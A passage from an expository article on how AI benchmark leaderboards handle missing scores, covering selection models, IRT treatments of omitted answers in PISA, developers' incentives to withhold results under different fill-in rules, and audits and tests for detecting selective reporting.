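Without an instrument, the correction depends on the assumed shape of the normal curves. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* tested this on simulated data with a $\rho$ of 0.9, using ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Where data were scarcest, the ranges from one version of the method contained the true value 88.9% of the time with an instrument and 40.3% without. Another version's ranges contained it 84.7% of the time without an instrument, but only because they were very wide, and its central predictions were badly wrong.

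Giving more weight to the kinds of results that developers rarely report doesn't solve the problem either. Even when the method used the exact chance that each result would be reported, and the data included an instrument, its ranges contained the true value only 43.1% of the time. When developers do report these kinds of results, the results tend to be unusually good, so extra weight can make the bias worse.

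In a pattern-mixture model, the unknown part is explicit. In the earlier example of ten similar models, four had no published score on the second benchmark. If those four would average $d$ points below the published average of 70, the mean for all ten is $70 - 0.4d$. The data can't determine $d$, so this amounts to a sensitivity analysis. For most leaderboards that is better than a Heckman correction without an instrument, whose estimate of the bias depends on little more than the assumed curves.

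### Giving the tendency to omit its own trait

Test takers who leave many items blank provide more information, because the blanks form a pattern. Holman and Glas, in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, use IRT to judge how far an analyst can ignore missing answers. In the version now named after them, each person $p$ has an ability $\theta_p$ and a tendency to answer $\xi_p$. With $\Psi(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the chance of getting item $i$ right and the chance of answering it are

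$$P(\text{right}) = \Psi\big(a_i(\theta_p-b_i)\big), \qquad P(\text{answered}) = \Psi(\xi_p-\beta_i)$$

The first equation is ordinary IRT, with difficulty $b_i$ and slope $a_i$. In the second, $\beta_i$ measures how readily people skip the item. The two traits follow a joint normal distribution, and the analyst estimates their correlation. If the correlation is zero, the blanks carry no information about ability and the analyst can ignore them.

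Identifying the model requires three things. First, the analyst sets the scale by fixing the average of both traits at 0 and the standard deviation of ability at 1. Second, many people must take the same items, so that the analyst can estimate ability from the recorded answers, the tendency to answer from the blanks, and the correlation from how the two vary together. Third, the analyst must assume that, among people with the same levels of both traits, whether someone answers an item doesn't depend on whether they would get it right. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because a blank doesn't show whether the person would have answered correctly.

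A more general model, named after Robert Mislevy and Pao-Kuei Wu, who wrote *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* in 1996, drops that assumption:

$$P(\text{answered}) = \Psi(\xi_p-\beta_i-\delta_i X_{pi})$$

Here $X_{pi}$ is 1 if the person would get the item right and 0 otherwise. When $\delta_i$ is 0, the model reduces to the two-trait model. When it is −10, people who would be right almost always answer, so a blank almost always means the person would have been wrong, and the analyst should score it as wrong.

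Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, fitted this model to the 2018 mathematics results from PISA, the OECD's international school test. The median $\delta_i$ across countries was −2.61 for questions where students wrote their own answers and −0.48 for multiple choice. For a student who has a 50% chance of being right and who responds 70% of the time when their answer would be wrong, these values imply that the student would have been right on about 9% of the written questions they left blank and 41% of the multiple-choice ones. Scoring blanks as wrong is therefore nearly correct for written questions but much too harsh for multiple choice.

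### How much omitted answers matter in school tests

In *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters when there are Omitted Responses*, Lord (1974) argued that analysts can't properly treat omitted items as wrong when estimating ability. Robitzsch disputes that this is always true. In simulations with 10% of answers missing, each method failed when its assumption was false. The table shows the error in average ability, in standard deviations.

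| What the blanks depended on | Blanks scored as wrong | Blanks ignored | Two-trait model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every blank hid a wrong answer | about 0 | +0.159 | +0.149 |
| Only the tendency to answer | −0.139 | +0.037 | about 0 |

On PISA's scale, where a standard deviation is 100 points, an error of 0.149 is about 15 points.

The real PISA data covered 167,092 students in 45 countries, and 8.4% of answers were missing in the average country. Robitzsch compared eleven ways of handling the missing answers. Across these methods, a country's highest and lowest ranks differed by an average of 2.4 places, and its highest and lowest mean scores differed by an average of 5.0 points, more than twice the typical standard error from sampling students.

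| Country | Answers missing | Blanks scored as wrong | Blanks ignored | Two-trait model | Mislevy–Wu model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.8% | 505.2 | 499.9 | 500.7 | 505.1 |
| Italy | 12.4% | 492.0 | 494.7 | 494.4 | 490.1 |
| Sweden | 12.7% | 491.8 | 501.3 | 501.1 | 497.9 |

Ireland ranked anywhere from 15th to 23rd, depending on the method. Ignoring blanks hurt it because Irish students left relatively few and every method set the overall average at 500. Italy and Sweden had similar shares of missing answers, but the Mislevy–Wu model lowered Italy's score and raised Sweden's. Almost half of Sweden's missing answers were at the end of the test, on questions students hadn't reached. The two-trait model gave nearly the same results as ignoring the blanks.

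Scoring blanks as wrong fitted the data better than the two-trait model in 35 of the 45 countries, and a Mislevy–Wu model with separate values for the two question formats fitted best in 39. This is useful evidence about these models, but Molenberghs and colleagues' proof means that a good fit can't show what the missing answers would have been.

The link between ability and answering can also vary by subject. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analysed a test in which the chance of answering depended strongly on ability for a set of mostly mathematical items, but only weakly for logic and verbal comprehension. It concluded that penalizing blanks was reasonable for the mostly mathematical set.

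Other researchers have found larger changes in rank by looking for students who weren't trying. *Taking PISA Seriously* (Akyol, Krishna and Wang, 2018) used data from the 2015 computer-based test to identify these students, and filled in their missing answers based on their other answers and those of similarly skilled students. Education Week (2018) reported that Portugal, which ranked 31st, might have reached 19th or 16th if its students had made every effort. Sweden could have gained as many as 11 places and Norway nine, while most countries at the very top and bottom would have moved little.

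Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier went further in a 2021 reanalysis of PISA in the journal *Science*, proposing separate reports of accuracy, speed and the tendency to answer. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), students in some countries work carefully but answer fewer questions, while those in others finish quickly and make more mistakes. The ranking of countries can therefore change with the weight given to each of the three measures.

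Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *Some thoughts on analytical choices in the scaling model for test scores*, object that countries could raise their scores under this approach by telling students to skip questions they can't answer. The model would also in effect score blanks differently across countries, because the links between ability, speed and answering differ between them. For official rankings, Robitzsch and Lüdtke would always score a skipped written question as wrong, even if another rule might suit research on individual students better.

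### Few models, and developers who see the score first

The two-trait model applies best to declined items. An AI system that says "I don't know" is in much the same position as a student who skips a question, since neither has seen the answer key, and a benchmark may have thousands of items from which to estimate the system's tendency to answer. The Mislevy–Wu model may be the better starting point, though, because a well-calibrated system declines mostly the items it would get wrong.

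The small number of AI models is a problem, however. Robitzsch had an average of 3,713 students per country, while AA-Omniscience launched with results for 36 models. The median correlation between students' ability and their tendency to answer was 0.46 in the two-trait model. Ignoring errors in measuring the traits, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.46 extends less than 0.03 either way with 3,713 test takers, but runs from about 0.15 to 0.69 with 36. Related models also share training methods, so 36 models may provide less information than 36 unrelated students would.

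The numbers are even worse for unreported benchmarks, because the tendency to publish depends mainly on the developer, and a few developers make most of the models with many published results. A developer's publishing habits may also change from one release to the next, depending on what its rivals have just published.

The more serious difference is that a student decides whether to answer without knowing the mark, while a developer can see the score first. This violates the two-trait model's central assumption, since two results from equally able models and equally selective developers can have different chances of publication if one score is lower. The Mislevy–Wu model allows for that in principle, but it treats each hidden answer as right or wrong, whereas a withheld benchmark score could be 20%, 50% or 70%. Leaderboard maintainers therefore can't use the PISA values of $\delta_i$ to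 work out how many points to subtract from a prediction.

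## How developers respond to each rule

A developer who knows how a leaderboard fills gaps can work out which results to leave out. Suppose a benchmark carries a share $w$ of the total weight, and the leaderboard fills a gap on it with a fixed value $f$. Publishing a score $s$ instead of leaving the gap changes the model's total by

$$w(s-f)$$

The developer gains by publishing only scores above the fill-in value $f$. With four equally weighted benchmarks and $f = 55$, publishing a 58 raises the total by 0.75 points, and publishing a 40 lowers it by 3.75.

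Model B from the earlier examples scores 88, 78, 58 and 48. Model K matches it on the first two benchmarks but scores 40 and 30 on the others, so B's true mean is 68 and K's is 59. Suppose both developers must publish the first two results and may withhold the other two. The last two columns show how far each developer can raise its model's total above the true mean.

| Rule | Values that fill gaps on benchmarks 3 and 4 | B's gain from hiding | K's gain from hiding |
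|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised average | 83 and 83 | 15 | 24 |
| Half median, half own mean | 69 and 64 | 6.75 | 15.75 |
| Linking | 58 and 48 | 0 | 9 |
| Medians | 55 and 45 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Linking, low end of the range | 44.5 and 34.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Zeros | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the gain is 0, the developer does best by publishing everything.

### Which results are worth hiding

A renormalised average rises only when a new score is above the average of the scores already published. A developer free to choose would therefore publish only the model's best result, and one who had to publish ten would pick the best ten. Even a record score can lower a model's average. If B scored 80 on benchmark 3, where the best published score is 75, publishing it would lower B's average from 83 to 82.

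When a leaderboard replaces missing scores with the median, developers benefit from hiding below-median results. They can benefit from hiding even more if the leaderboard keeps recalculating the median from published scores. Suppose each generation of models has scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the leaderboard uses the median of the previous generation's published scores. If the median starts at 50, developers hide everything below 50, which raises the published median to 75. The next generation's developers hide everything below 75, and by the fourth generation they publish only scores above 93.75. Keeping old scores in the calculation would slow this down, and using a median from independent test runs would prevent it. The method that fills gaps in rankings also rewards developers for hiding results that would rank below the middle, because it gives an untested model the middle place.

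BenchLM claimed that its even blend of the median and the model's own mean made full disclosure the dominant strategy, a developer's best choice whatever others do. The claim fails whenever the true score is below the filled-in one. B's developer loses 3.8 points by publishing the 58. Replacing the filled-in 69 with 58 accounts for 2.75 of that, and the rest comes from lowering B's own mean, which also reduces the value filled in for benchmark 4. Publishing the 48 too brings the total loss to 6.75. The claim holds for some very strong models. One that scores 98, 96, 90 and 88 would drop from 93 to 85.25 by hiding its last two results. The blend improves on a renormalised average by more than halving what B could gain, but it still rewards an ordinary model for hiding its results on hard benchmarks.

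Linking removes that reward, because B's other results already predict the 58 and 48. But K's public scores are the same as B's, so the leaderboard also gives K a 58 and a 48. That raises K's mean by 9 points, making it equal to B's.

Under linking, a developer gains by hiding results that are worse than the model's other results predict, even if they are its highest scores. Suppose the benchmark averages are 85, 75, 55 and 45, and a model that specializes in hard tasks scores 80, 70, 65 and 55, for a true mean of 67.5. If its developer publishes only the 65 and 55, each 10 points above average, simple linking fills the gaps with 95 and 85 and gives the model a mean of 75.

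A leaderboard can widen a model's margin of error when results are missing, but this changes the ranking only if the margin affects the sort order. If the leaderboard sorts by the central estimate, K keeps its 9-point gain, with the wider range shown beside its score. If it sorts by the low end of the range, each missing result lowers the score more. BenchPress's 90% ranges are about 27 points wide on average, so using the low end subtracts about 13.5 points from each prediction. Developers would then hide only results more than about 13.5 points below the prediction. K's gain shrinks to 2.25 points, but a developer who never ran the two tests loses 6.75 points from the model's predicted mean.

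If missing scores count as zero, a developer gains nothing by withholding a positive score. Comparing models only on benchmarks they have all taken avoids filling in missing scores, but a developer can still gain by withholding a low score, because that removes the benchmark from every model's average. Suppose one model scores 70, 60 and 50 on three benchmarks and its rival scores 60, 62 and 52. The first model leads by 60 to 58 on average. If the rival's developer withholds the 60, the comparison drops the first benchmark and the rival leads by 57 to 55.

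It is less clear how often developers act on these incentives. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for instance, found no statistically significant evidence of selective reporting.

### When a gap counts as bad news

Economists have studied what buyers infer from a seller's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that the seller can't lie on the label. If the label gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would earn more by saying that there were at least three.

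The same reasoning applies to a benchmark that every developer has run, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the leaderboard counts a gap as 50, developers with scores below 50 withhold them, and the withheld scores average 25. If the leaderboard then counts a gap as 25 to match, developers with scores between 25 and 50 publish, and the average withheld score falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst model has a gap, because the best score in any withheld group is above the group's average and its developer gains by publishing.

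A leaderboard can't calculate the average of unpublished scores, but it can reach the same end point by giving every missing score the lowest plausible value. This is less harsh than it looks if every developer has run the test and can publish at no cost, because any developer with a better score can publish it instead.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only $k$ pieces of data. The salesman then reports the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a release post are in much the same position, since the post covers only a fraction of existing benchmarks. Milgrom assumed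 that all the data came from the same kind of distribution, so a reader would have to adjust the scores for difficulty before making the same inference.

Public score tables are mostly empty, so unravelling has clearly not happened there. One possible reason is that publishing has a cost, for example if a detailed result helps rivals. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for this case. A developer whose score is exactly at the cut-off $T$ must be indifferent between publishing, which is worth $T$ minus the cost $c$, and staying silent, which earns the average of the hidden scores. With scores spread evenly from 0 upwards, that average is $T/2$, so

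$$T - c = \frac{T}{2}, \qquad T = 2c$$

If publishing a score is as bad for a developer as losing 5 points, developers hide scores below 10. A burden this small therefore explains only a little hiding. More likely, most of the missing scores are missing because many developers never ran the tests.

### When nobody can tell who ran the test

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith explains it, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones.

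For a leaderboard, suppose a share $q$ of developers never ran the benchmark, and nobody can tell which ones. Their models would have averaged 50. The others ran it and hide any score below a cut-off $T$. It is easier to work with $t = T/100$, so that scores run from 0 to 1. The gaps then come from two groups:

- untested models, which are a share $q$ of all models and would average $1/2$
- tested models with hidden scores, which are a share $(1-q)t$ and average $t/2$

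If each gap earns the average score of all the models with gaps, and a developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, then

$$t = \frac{q\cdot\frac12 + (1-q)t\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{q + (1-q)t}$$

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives $t^2 = q(1-t)^2$. Taking square roots gives $t = \sqrt q\,(1-t)$, and so

$$T = \frac{100\sqrt q}{1+\sqrt q}$$

When $q$ is one quarter, $T$ is 100 × 0.5/1.5, or about 33. Among 100 models, 25 are untested and would average 50 if tested. Of the 75 tested models, 25 score below 33, with an average of about 17, and their developers withhold those scores. The average over all 50 gaps is therefore about 33, which equals $T$, as the condition requires.

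The formula also gives the share of models with gaps, which works out as $\sqrt q$.

| Never ran the test | Developers hide scores below | Models with a gap | Gaps that hide a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 81% | 47 | 90% | 10% |

A gap is therefore much stronger evidence of a low score on a benchmark that most similar models report than on one that few do. If four-fifths of comparable models have a published score, the model implies that 80% of the gaps hide scores below 17. At the 7.6% coverage of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's raw table, it implies that only 7.6% of the gaps hide scores below the cut-off, which is then 48, just below average. A leaderboard could set a different fill-in value for each benchmark, lowering it as more comparable models report results.

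The exact numbers depend on scores being evenly spread and on untested models being no worse than tested ones. But the cut-off is below the overall average for any spread of scores, so the average is always too high a fill-in value in this model. With $q$ at one quarter, filling gaps with 50 would lead developers to hide every score below 50, and the models with gaps would then average only 35.

Dye's solution gives 33 to every model with a gap. This is fair to those models as a group but unfair to the untested ones, which would have averaged 50, while the models with hidden scores average 17. Only evidence about who ran the test could distinguish the two groups.

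### Rules that leave nothing to gain by hiding

Computer scientists have tried to design decision rules that give people no reason to hide data. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021), Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues studied classifiers, which are programs that accept or reject applicants for a loan or a college place. They call a classifier truthful if no rejected applicant could have gained acceptance by withholding data.

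Truthfulness can require rejecting applicants who would ideally be accepted, as the paper's example of two American college entrance tests shows. An applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can report only the ACT. A college that accepts applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score must therefore also accept those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. In the example, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both groups, even though it would ideally accept someone who had taken only the ACT and done well.

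Krishnaswamy and colleagues developed three truthful methods:

- MINCUT lists every combination of data that an applicant could report and marks each one "accept" or "reject". It finds the marking with the fewest errors in which hiding data never helps. The method is optimal when the true distribution of applicants is known, but it generalizes badly when there are too many combinations for the available data.
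- HILL-CLIMBING combines several simpler classifiers, each of which needs particular pieces of data and rejects anyone who lacks one. An applicant gets in if any of them says yes. The method trains each classifier in turn on the applicants that all the others reject.
- IC-LR (incentive-compatible logistic regression) adds up points for each piece of data. It counts missing data as zero and never gives a reported value negative points, so leaving something out can't raise the total.

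The researchers tested these methods on credit data from four countries, using four facts about each applicant. They deleted 20% of the values at random so that some information would be missing by chance rather than withheld. Half of the applicants in each set deserved credit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
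|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled with averages, honest applicants | 79.6 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 67.0 |
| Gaps filled with averages, strategic applicants | 79.1 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| HILL-CLIMBING | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| MINCUT | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| IC-LR | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |

Filling gaps with averages worked best when applicants were honest. When they withheld facts strategically, its accuracy fell by more than 8 points in Germany but hardly at all in Australia. The Australian averages counted against applicants, so they had little reason to hide anything. With all the available facts instead of four, strategic withholding reduced the method's accuracy to between 50% and 52% in Germany, Poland and Taiwan. The accuracy of a version of IC-LR that sorted numerical values into ranges stayed between 65% and 81% in all four countries.

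A leaderboard rule is truthful if removing a published result never raises a model's total. Such a rule can never score a bad result below a missing one, so it has to be hard on missing results or lenient with bad ones. Scoring missing results as zero is truthful in the same way as IC-LR. A gentler rule could copy HILL-CLIMBING and give each model its mean over all four benchmarks or its mean over the first two minus 30 points, whichever is higher. B would get 68 and K would get 59, their true means. A model with only the 88 and 78 would get 53, compared with 41.5 if missing results counted as zero. But a model with 88, 78, 10 and 4 would also get 53, although its true mean is 45.

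Two assumptions behind these methods fit a leaderboard poorly. The first is that honestly reported data is available. Krishnaswamy and colleagues train their classifiers on such data, but public benchmark tables already reflect developers' choices about what to report. A leaderboard would need complete sets of scores from independent testers to set a deduction such as the 30 points. The second assumption is that each result is independent, as it is for loan applicants. On a leaderboard, publishing a score can change the medians or difficulty estimates that affect a rival's total. A developer might therefore withhold a score that would help a rival, even if publishing it would not lower its own model's total.

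### How colleges treat missing test scores

Many American colleges no longer require test scores, so, like a leaderboard, they must decide how to treat missing ones. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) models a college that assigns each missing score a number, which may depend on the student's grades and background. A student submits a score only if it is higher than that number, and the same condition applies to a developer.

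The model includes two kinds of policy for students who don't submit a score. Under flexible imputation, the college can assign them any score, including one so low that every student submits. Under restricted imputation, something outside the model, such as a legal or cultural norm, fixes the assigned score. One such norm is "no adverse inference", under which the college assigns the score that a student's other information predicts and infers nothing from the decision not to submit. Linking treats AI models the same way.

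Full unravelling doesn't happen in this model because the college commits in advance to how it will treat missing scores and doesn't change this when it sees who withholds them. Dessein and colleagues cite a report that fewer than half of early-decision applicants in the fall of 2022 submitted scores. They also cite evidence that students withheld low scores and considered their other grades and each college's selectivity and policy.

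A college might choose to see fewer scores because it faces social pressure. Suppose the public wants the college to admit everyone who scores above 40, but the college wants only students above 60. If it treats missing scores as 60 and admits only students who submit something higher, everyone at or below 60 withholds their score. These students average 30, below the public's cutoff of 40, so the public agrees with rejecting them. With flexible imputation, a college never does worse than if it required scores, and it sometimes does better. With a fixed number, it does worse when social pressure is weak or when its preferences are close to the public's.

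The part about commitment fits leaderboards well. An operator can publish a formula and stick to it, so developers can calculate exactly what a missing score is worth, while students have to guess. Social pressure fits less well, because an operator who only wants an accurate ranking has no reason to avoid seeing scores. In related work, the same economists show that a college generally can't benefit from making scores optional if it can use them however it likes and commit to how it will use them. But their model gives every student a score at no cost, so it leaves out the main argument for tolerating gaps on a leaderboard, which is the cost of running the tests.

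Colleges, like AI developers, can improve their own rankings by allowing results to be withheld. Going test-optional raises the average of the submitted scores, which can move a college up in national rankings.

### Entering more versions of a model

A rule that gives developers no reason to hide anything can still reward them for entering the same model more than once. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers and so has no benchmark results to leave out. The votes are noisy, and the models are so close that the top one beat the 20th in only 58% of their match-ups at the time of the study.

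Suppose two developers have equally good models, so each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one enters an identical copy of its model, three equal models compete, and that developer's chance rises to two-thirds.

Hays and colleagues propose asking developers to rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. In the example, the developer has to name one copy as better. If that copy scores higher, it keeps its score, and if it scores lower, the other copy drops to the same level. Either way, the developer's top score is the named copy's score, so the developer's chance returns to 50%. In general, adding copies can still bring a small gain, but the upper limit on that gain halves when the number of votes per pair quadruples. A similar rule could help when a developer submits several near-identical versions to a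 benchmark leaderboard, provided all the versions are public.

### What harsh rules cost

Low fill-in values encourage testing as well as disclosure. Suppose a developer hasn't run a benchmark and expects a score anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. The chance of beating the fill-in value $f$ is $(100-f)/100$, and the average margin in those cases is $(100-f)/2$. If the developer can hide a bad result, running the test is worth on average

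$$\frac{(100-f)^2}{200}$$

points on that benchmark. This comes to 12.5 points when a gap earns 50, 22 when it earns 33, and 50 when it earns 0. Zeros therefore make running a test worth four times as much as a fill-in value of 50 does.

Large companies can easily afford to respond. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model but a lot for a university group. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how eight computer science researchers use leaderboards, notes that researchers without industry-scale computing are also at a disadvantage when journals and conferences expect comparisons with the latest top-ranked models. Only one participant raised this, so the study is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but a leaderboard that counted gaps as zeros would probably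 make it worse.

Some developers also have good reasons for leaving out a result. A text-only model can't take an image test. If a developer finds that a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training data, the honest response is to omit the result. A rule that counts missing results as zero penalizes developers who do this and rewards those who publish the inflated score.

Requiring developers to publish every result they have can discourage testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller will test a product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory. The formula above helps explain why. If developers must publish whatever they find, a gap can only mean that nobody ran the test, so its fair value is 50. Developers who also expect to score 50 on average then gain nothing by running the test, and even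 a small cost can deter them. When disclosure is voluntary, readers treat gaps with suspicion, which gives developers a reason to test.

Harsh rules, such as counting a missing score as zero, also give developers an incentive to create new benchmarks. Suppose model A averages 70 over four benchmarks and model B averages 68. B's developer then releases a fifth benchmark, on which B scores 60, and the leaderboard adds it before anyone has tested A. If A's missing score counts as zero, A's average falls to 56 and B's to 66.4, so B takes the lead though neither model has changed. If the leaderboard instead fills the gap with a predicted score of 62, A stays ahead, 68.4 to 66.4. A leaderboard that uses zeros therefore needs to delay counting new benchmarks until rivals have had time to run them.

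A developer who designs a benchmark can also choose what it reveals. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. Their theory covers sellers who don't know the quality of their product before testing it, which fits a developer with an untested model fairly well. They suggest that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for passing, and a leaderboard could do the same by refusing new benchmarks that nearly every model would pass.

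The table compares the incentives under each rule. The row for a fill-in value that falls as coverage rises comes from applying Dye's model to each benchmark separately.

| Rule | What it rewards | What it deters | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised average | Publishing only the highest scores, mostly from easy benchmarks | Reporting hard benchmarks, even with a record score | Developers who publish everything |
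| Medians, or the middle place in a ranking | Hiding results in the bottom half | Hiding results in the top half | Strong models with innocent gaps, and weak models with complete results |
| Half median, half own mean | Hiding results below the midpoint of the two | Gaps in the results of very strong models | Ordinary models with complete results |
| Linking | Hiding results that are worse than the others predict | Choosing benchmarks because they are easy | Even performers competing with models that hide a weak field |
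| Linking, low end of the range | Hiding only very disappointing results | Hiding slightly disappointing ones | Developers who can't afford many tests |
| Fill-in value that falls as coverage rises | Hiding the worst results | Hiding middling results on popular benchmarks | Untested models on popular benchmarks |
| Shared benchmarks only | Withholding results where rivals do better | Inventing benchmarks that rivals haven't run | Models whose best benchmark a rival withholds |
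| Minimum number of results | Publishing the best results up to the minimum | Ranking on one or two results | Developers who can't afford the minimum |
| Zeros | Running every benchmark, and inventing new ones | Hiding any result | Small developers, and models with a good reason for a gap |

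## Detecting and preventing selective reporting

Under most ranking rules, developers can benefit from hiding some results, but readers can't tell from a blank in a score table whether someone hid a result. Outsiders can look for signs of hiding by rerunning benchmarks, comparing which results developers list for related models, and checking whether scores that appear late are worse than expected.

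### Rerunning benchmarks

*GardenBench* (2026) cites a 2023 case in which outside researchers measured 65.22% for Google's Gemini on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Google's own paper had reported 71.8%. Both sides published a score, so the gap is evidence about how Google obtained its result, not about withheld results. To learn about those, a tester has to run the benchmarks that the developer left out.

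An outsider's runs of the omitted benchmarks need a baseline, because the outsider's software and settings may lower every score. Suppose the outsider's scores are 3 points below the developer's on the published benchmarks and 11 points below the predicted scores on the omitted ones. The set-up could explain 3 of the 11 points. The other 8 suggest that the developer left out its weaker results.

A score that appears in several reports may come from a single run by the model's developer. *The novelty exposed* (2026), an audit of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 22 copied at least some of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the comparison models under one set-up, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

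### Comparing lists of benchmarks

Developers often release a model in several sizes. If a developer reports twelve benchmarks for the small and large versions but only eleven for the medium one, cost is unlikely to explain the omission. No published study seems to have compared benchmark lists across model sizes in this way. The closest is *ES-Trace* (2026), which examined what developers of coding models disclose about the ethical sourcing of their data. Large changes in disclosure occurred in 6.9% of comparisons between neighbouring releases, 4.82 times the rate of about 1.4% between different sizes of the same release. If benchmark lists are similarly stable across sizes, a missing result would be unusual. *ES-Trace* also found that relying on model cards alone can give the wrong impression of whether disclosure has improved, so anyone comparing benchmark lists should search the technical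 reports too.

Benchmarks that disappear between releases are weaker evidence of selective reporting. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared what developers disclosed about training in 24 pairs of releases, and counted 28 gains and 38 losses. Disclosure evidently lapses often, even when there is no bad score to hide. Developers also drop benchmarks that their models have nearly solved. If the previous model scored 97% on a dropped benchmark, that is probably the reason, but if it scored 60% and rivals still report the benchmark, an independent run would be worthwhile.

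### Testing scores that appear late

If developers withhold disappointing results, scores that become public long after a model's release should, on average, be lower than the predictions made at release. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Testing whether late scores fall short of BenchPress's predictions would take a fair amount of data. BenchPress's 90% ranges correspond to a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the average error of 30 late scores would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. An average shortfall of 3 points would then only just be distinguishable from chance. Several late scores for the same model would provide less evidence than the same number of scores for different models, because their errors are correlated. The analyst should also subtract the average error on scores that appeared on time, in case the predictions are too high in general.

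### The Evaluation Cards audit

All these checks depend on knowing who produced each score and how. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results included scores for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, about 1.4% of those possible. For 98.2% of the pairs with scores, only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a result. Results that came only from the developer were most common on benchmarks for agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

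If only the developer runs a benchmark, nobody can compare the developer's score with an independent one, and any result the developer omits stays out of the public record.

Run settings are mostly missing too. Reuel and colleagues looked for a few basic ones, such as maximum answer length and temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same pair, the outsider's records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developer's included none.

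When organizations report different scores for the same model, the disagreement is hard to interpret without the evaluation settings. Of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model, 94 had scores that differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. A developer might have picked its best run, or the organizations might have used different prompts. Developers can also try several prompts and publish only the best result, which fills the cell in the table but hides the worse runs.

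### The Leaderboard Illusion

Arena ranks models by users' votes, so developers can't leave individual benchmark scores blank. But they can test several versions of a model there privately and release only one, which leaves the other versions off the leaderboard entirely.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice using about 2 million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models unusually rarely.

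"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private tests in about 5,800 match-ups collected from the live Chatbot Arena site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 anonymous versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4 and another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The paper found no private tests by academic labs. Arena didn't require developers to publish every version's score, so a developer could publish only the best one.

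Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores had margins of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average by chance alone, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. Even so, a developer who enters the same model twice and keeps the higher score can gain several places without improving the model.

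The study found other inequalities in how Arena treated developers:

- **Sampling.** On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of match-ups, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.
- **Removal.** Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, or nearly so, without notice, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Removal was more common for open models (about 88%) than for proprietary ones (80%). If users' questions change after a model leaves, its old votes no longer reflect how it would do, and a simulation showed that this can also reorder the models that remain.
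- **Access to questions.** More match-ups give a developer more user questions to train on. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions with an AI judge. Its MMLU score fell slightly.

### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

If 27 versions are equally good, only luck separates their scores. A single score has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors above the true value. With 27 independent scores, the chance that at least one is that high is

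$$1 - 0.9772^{27} \approx 46\%$$

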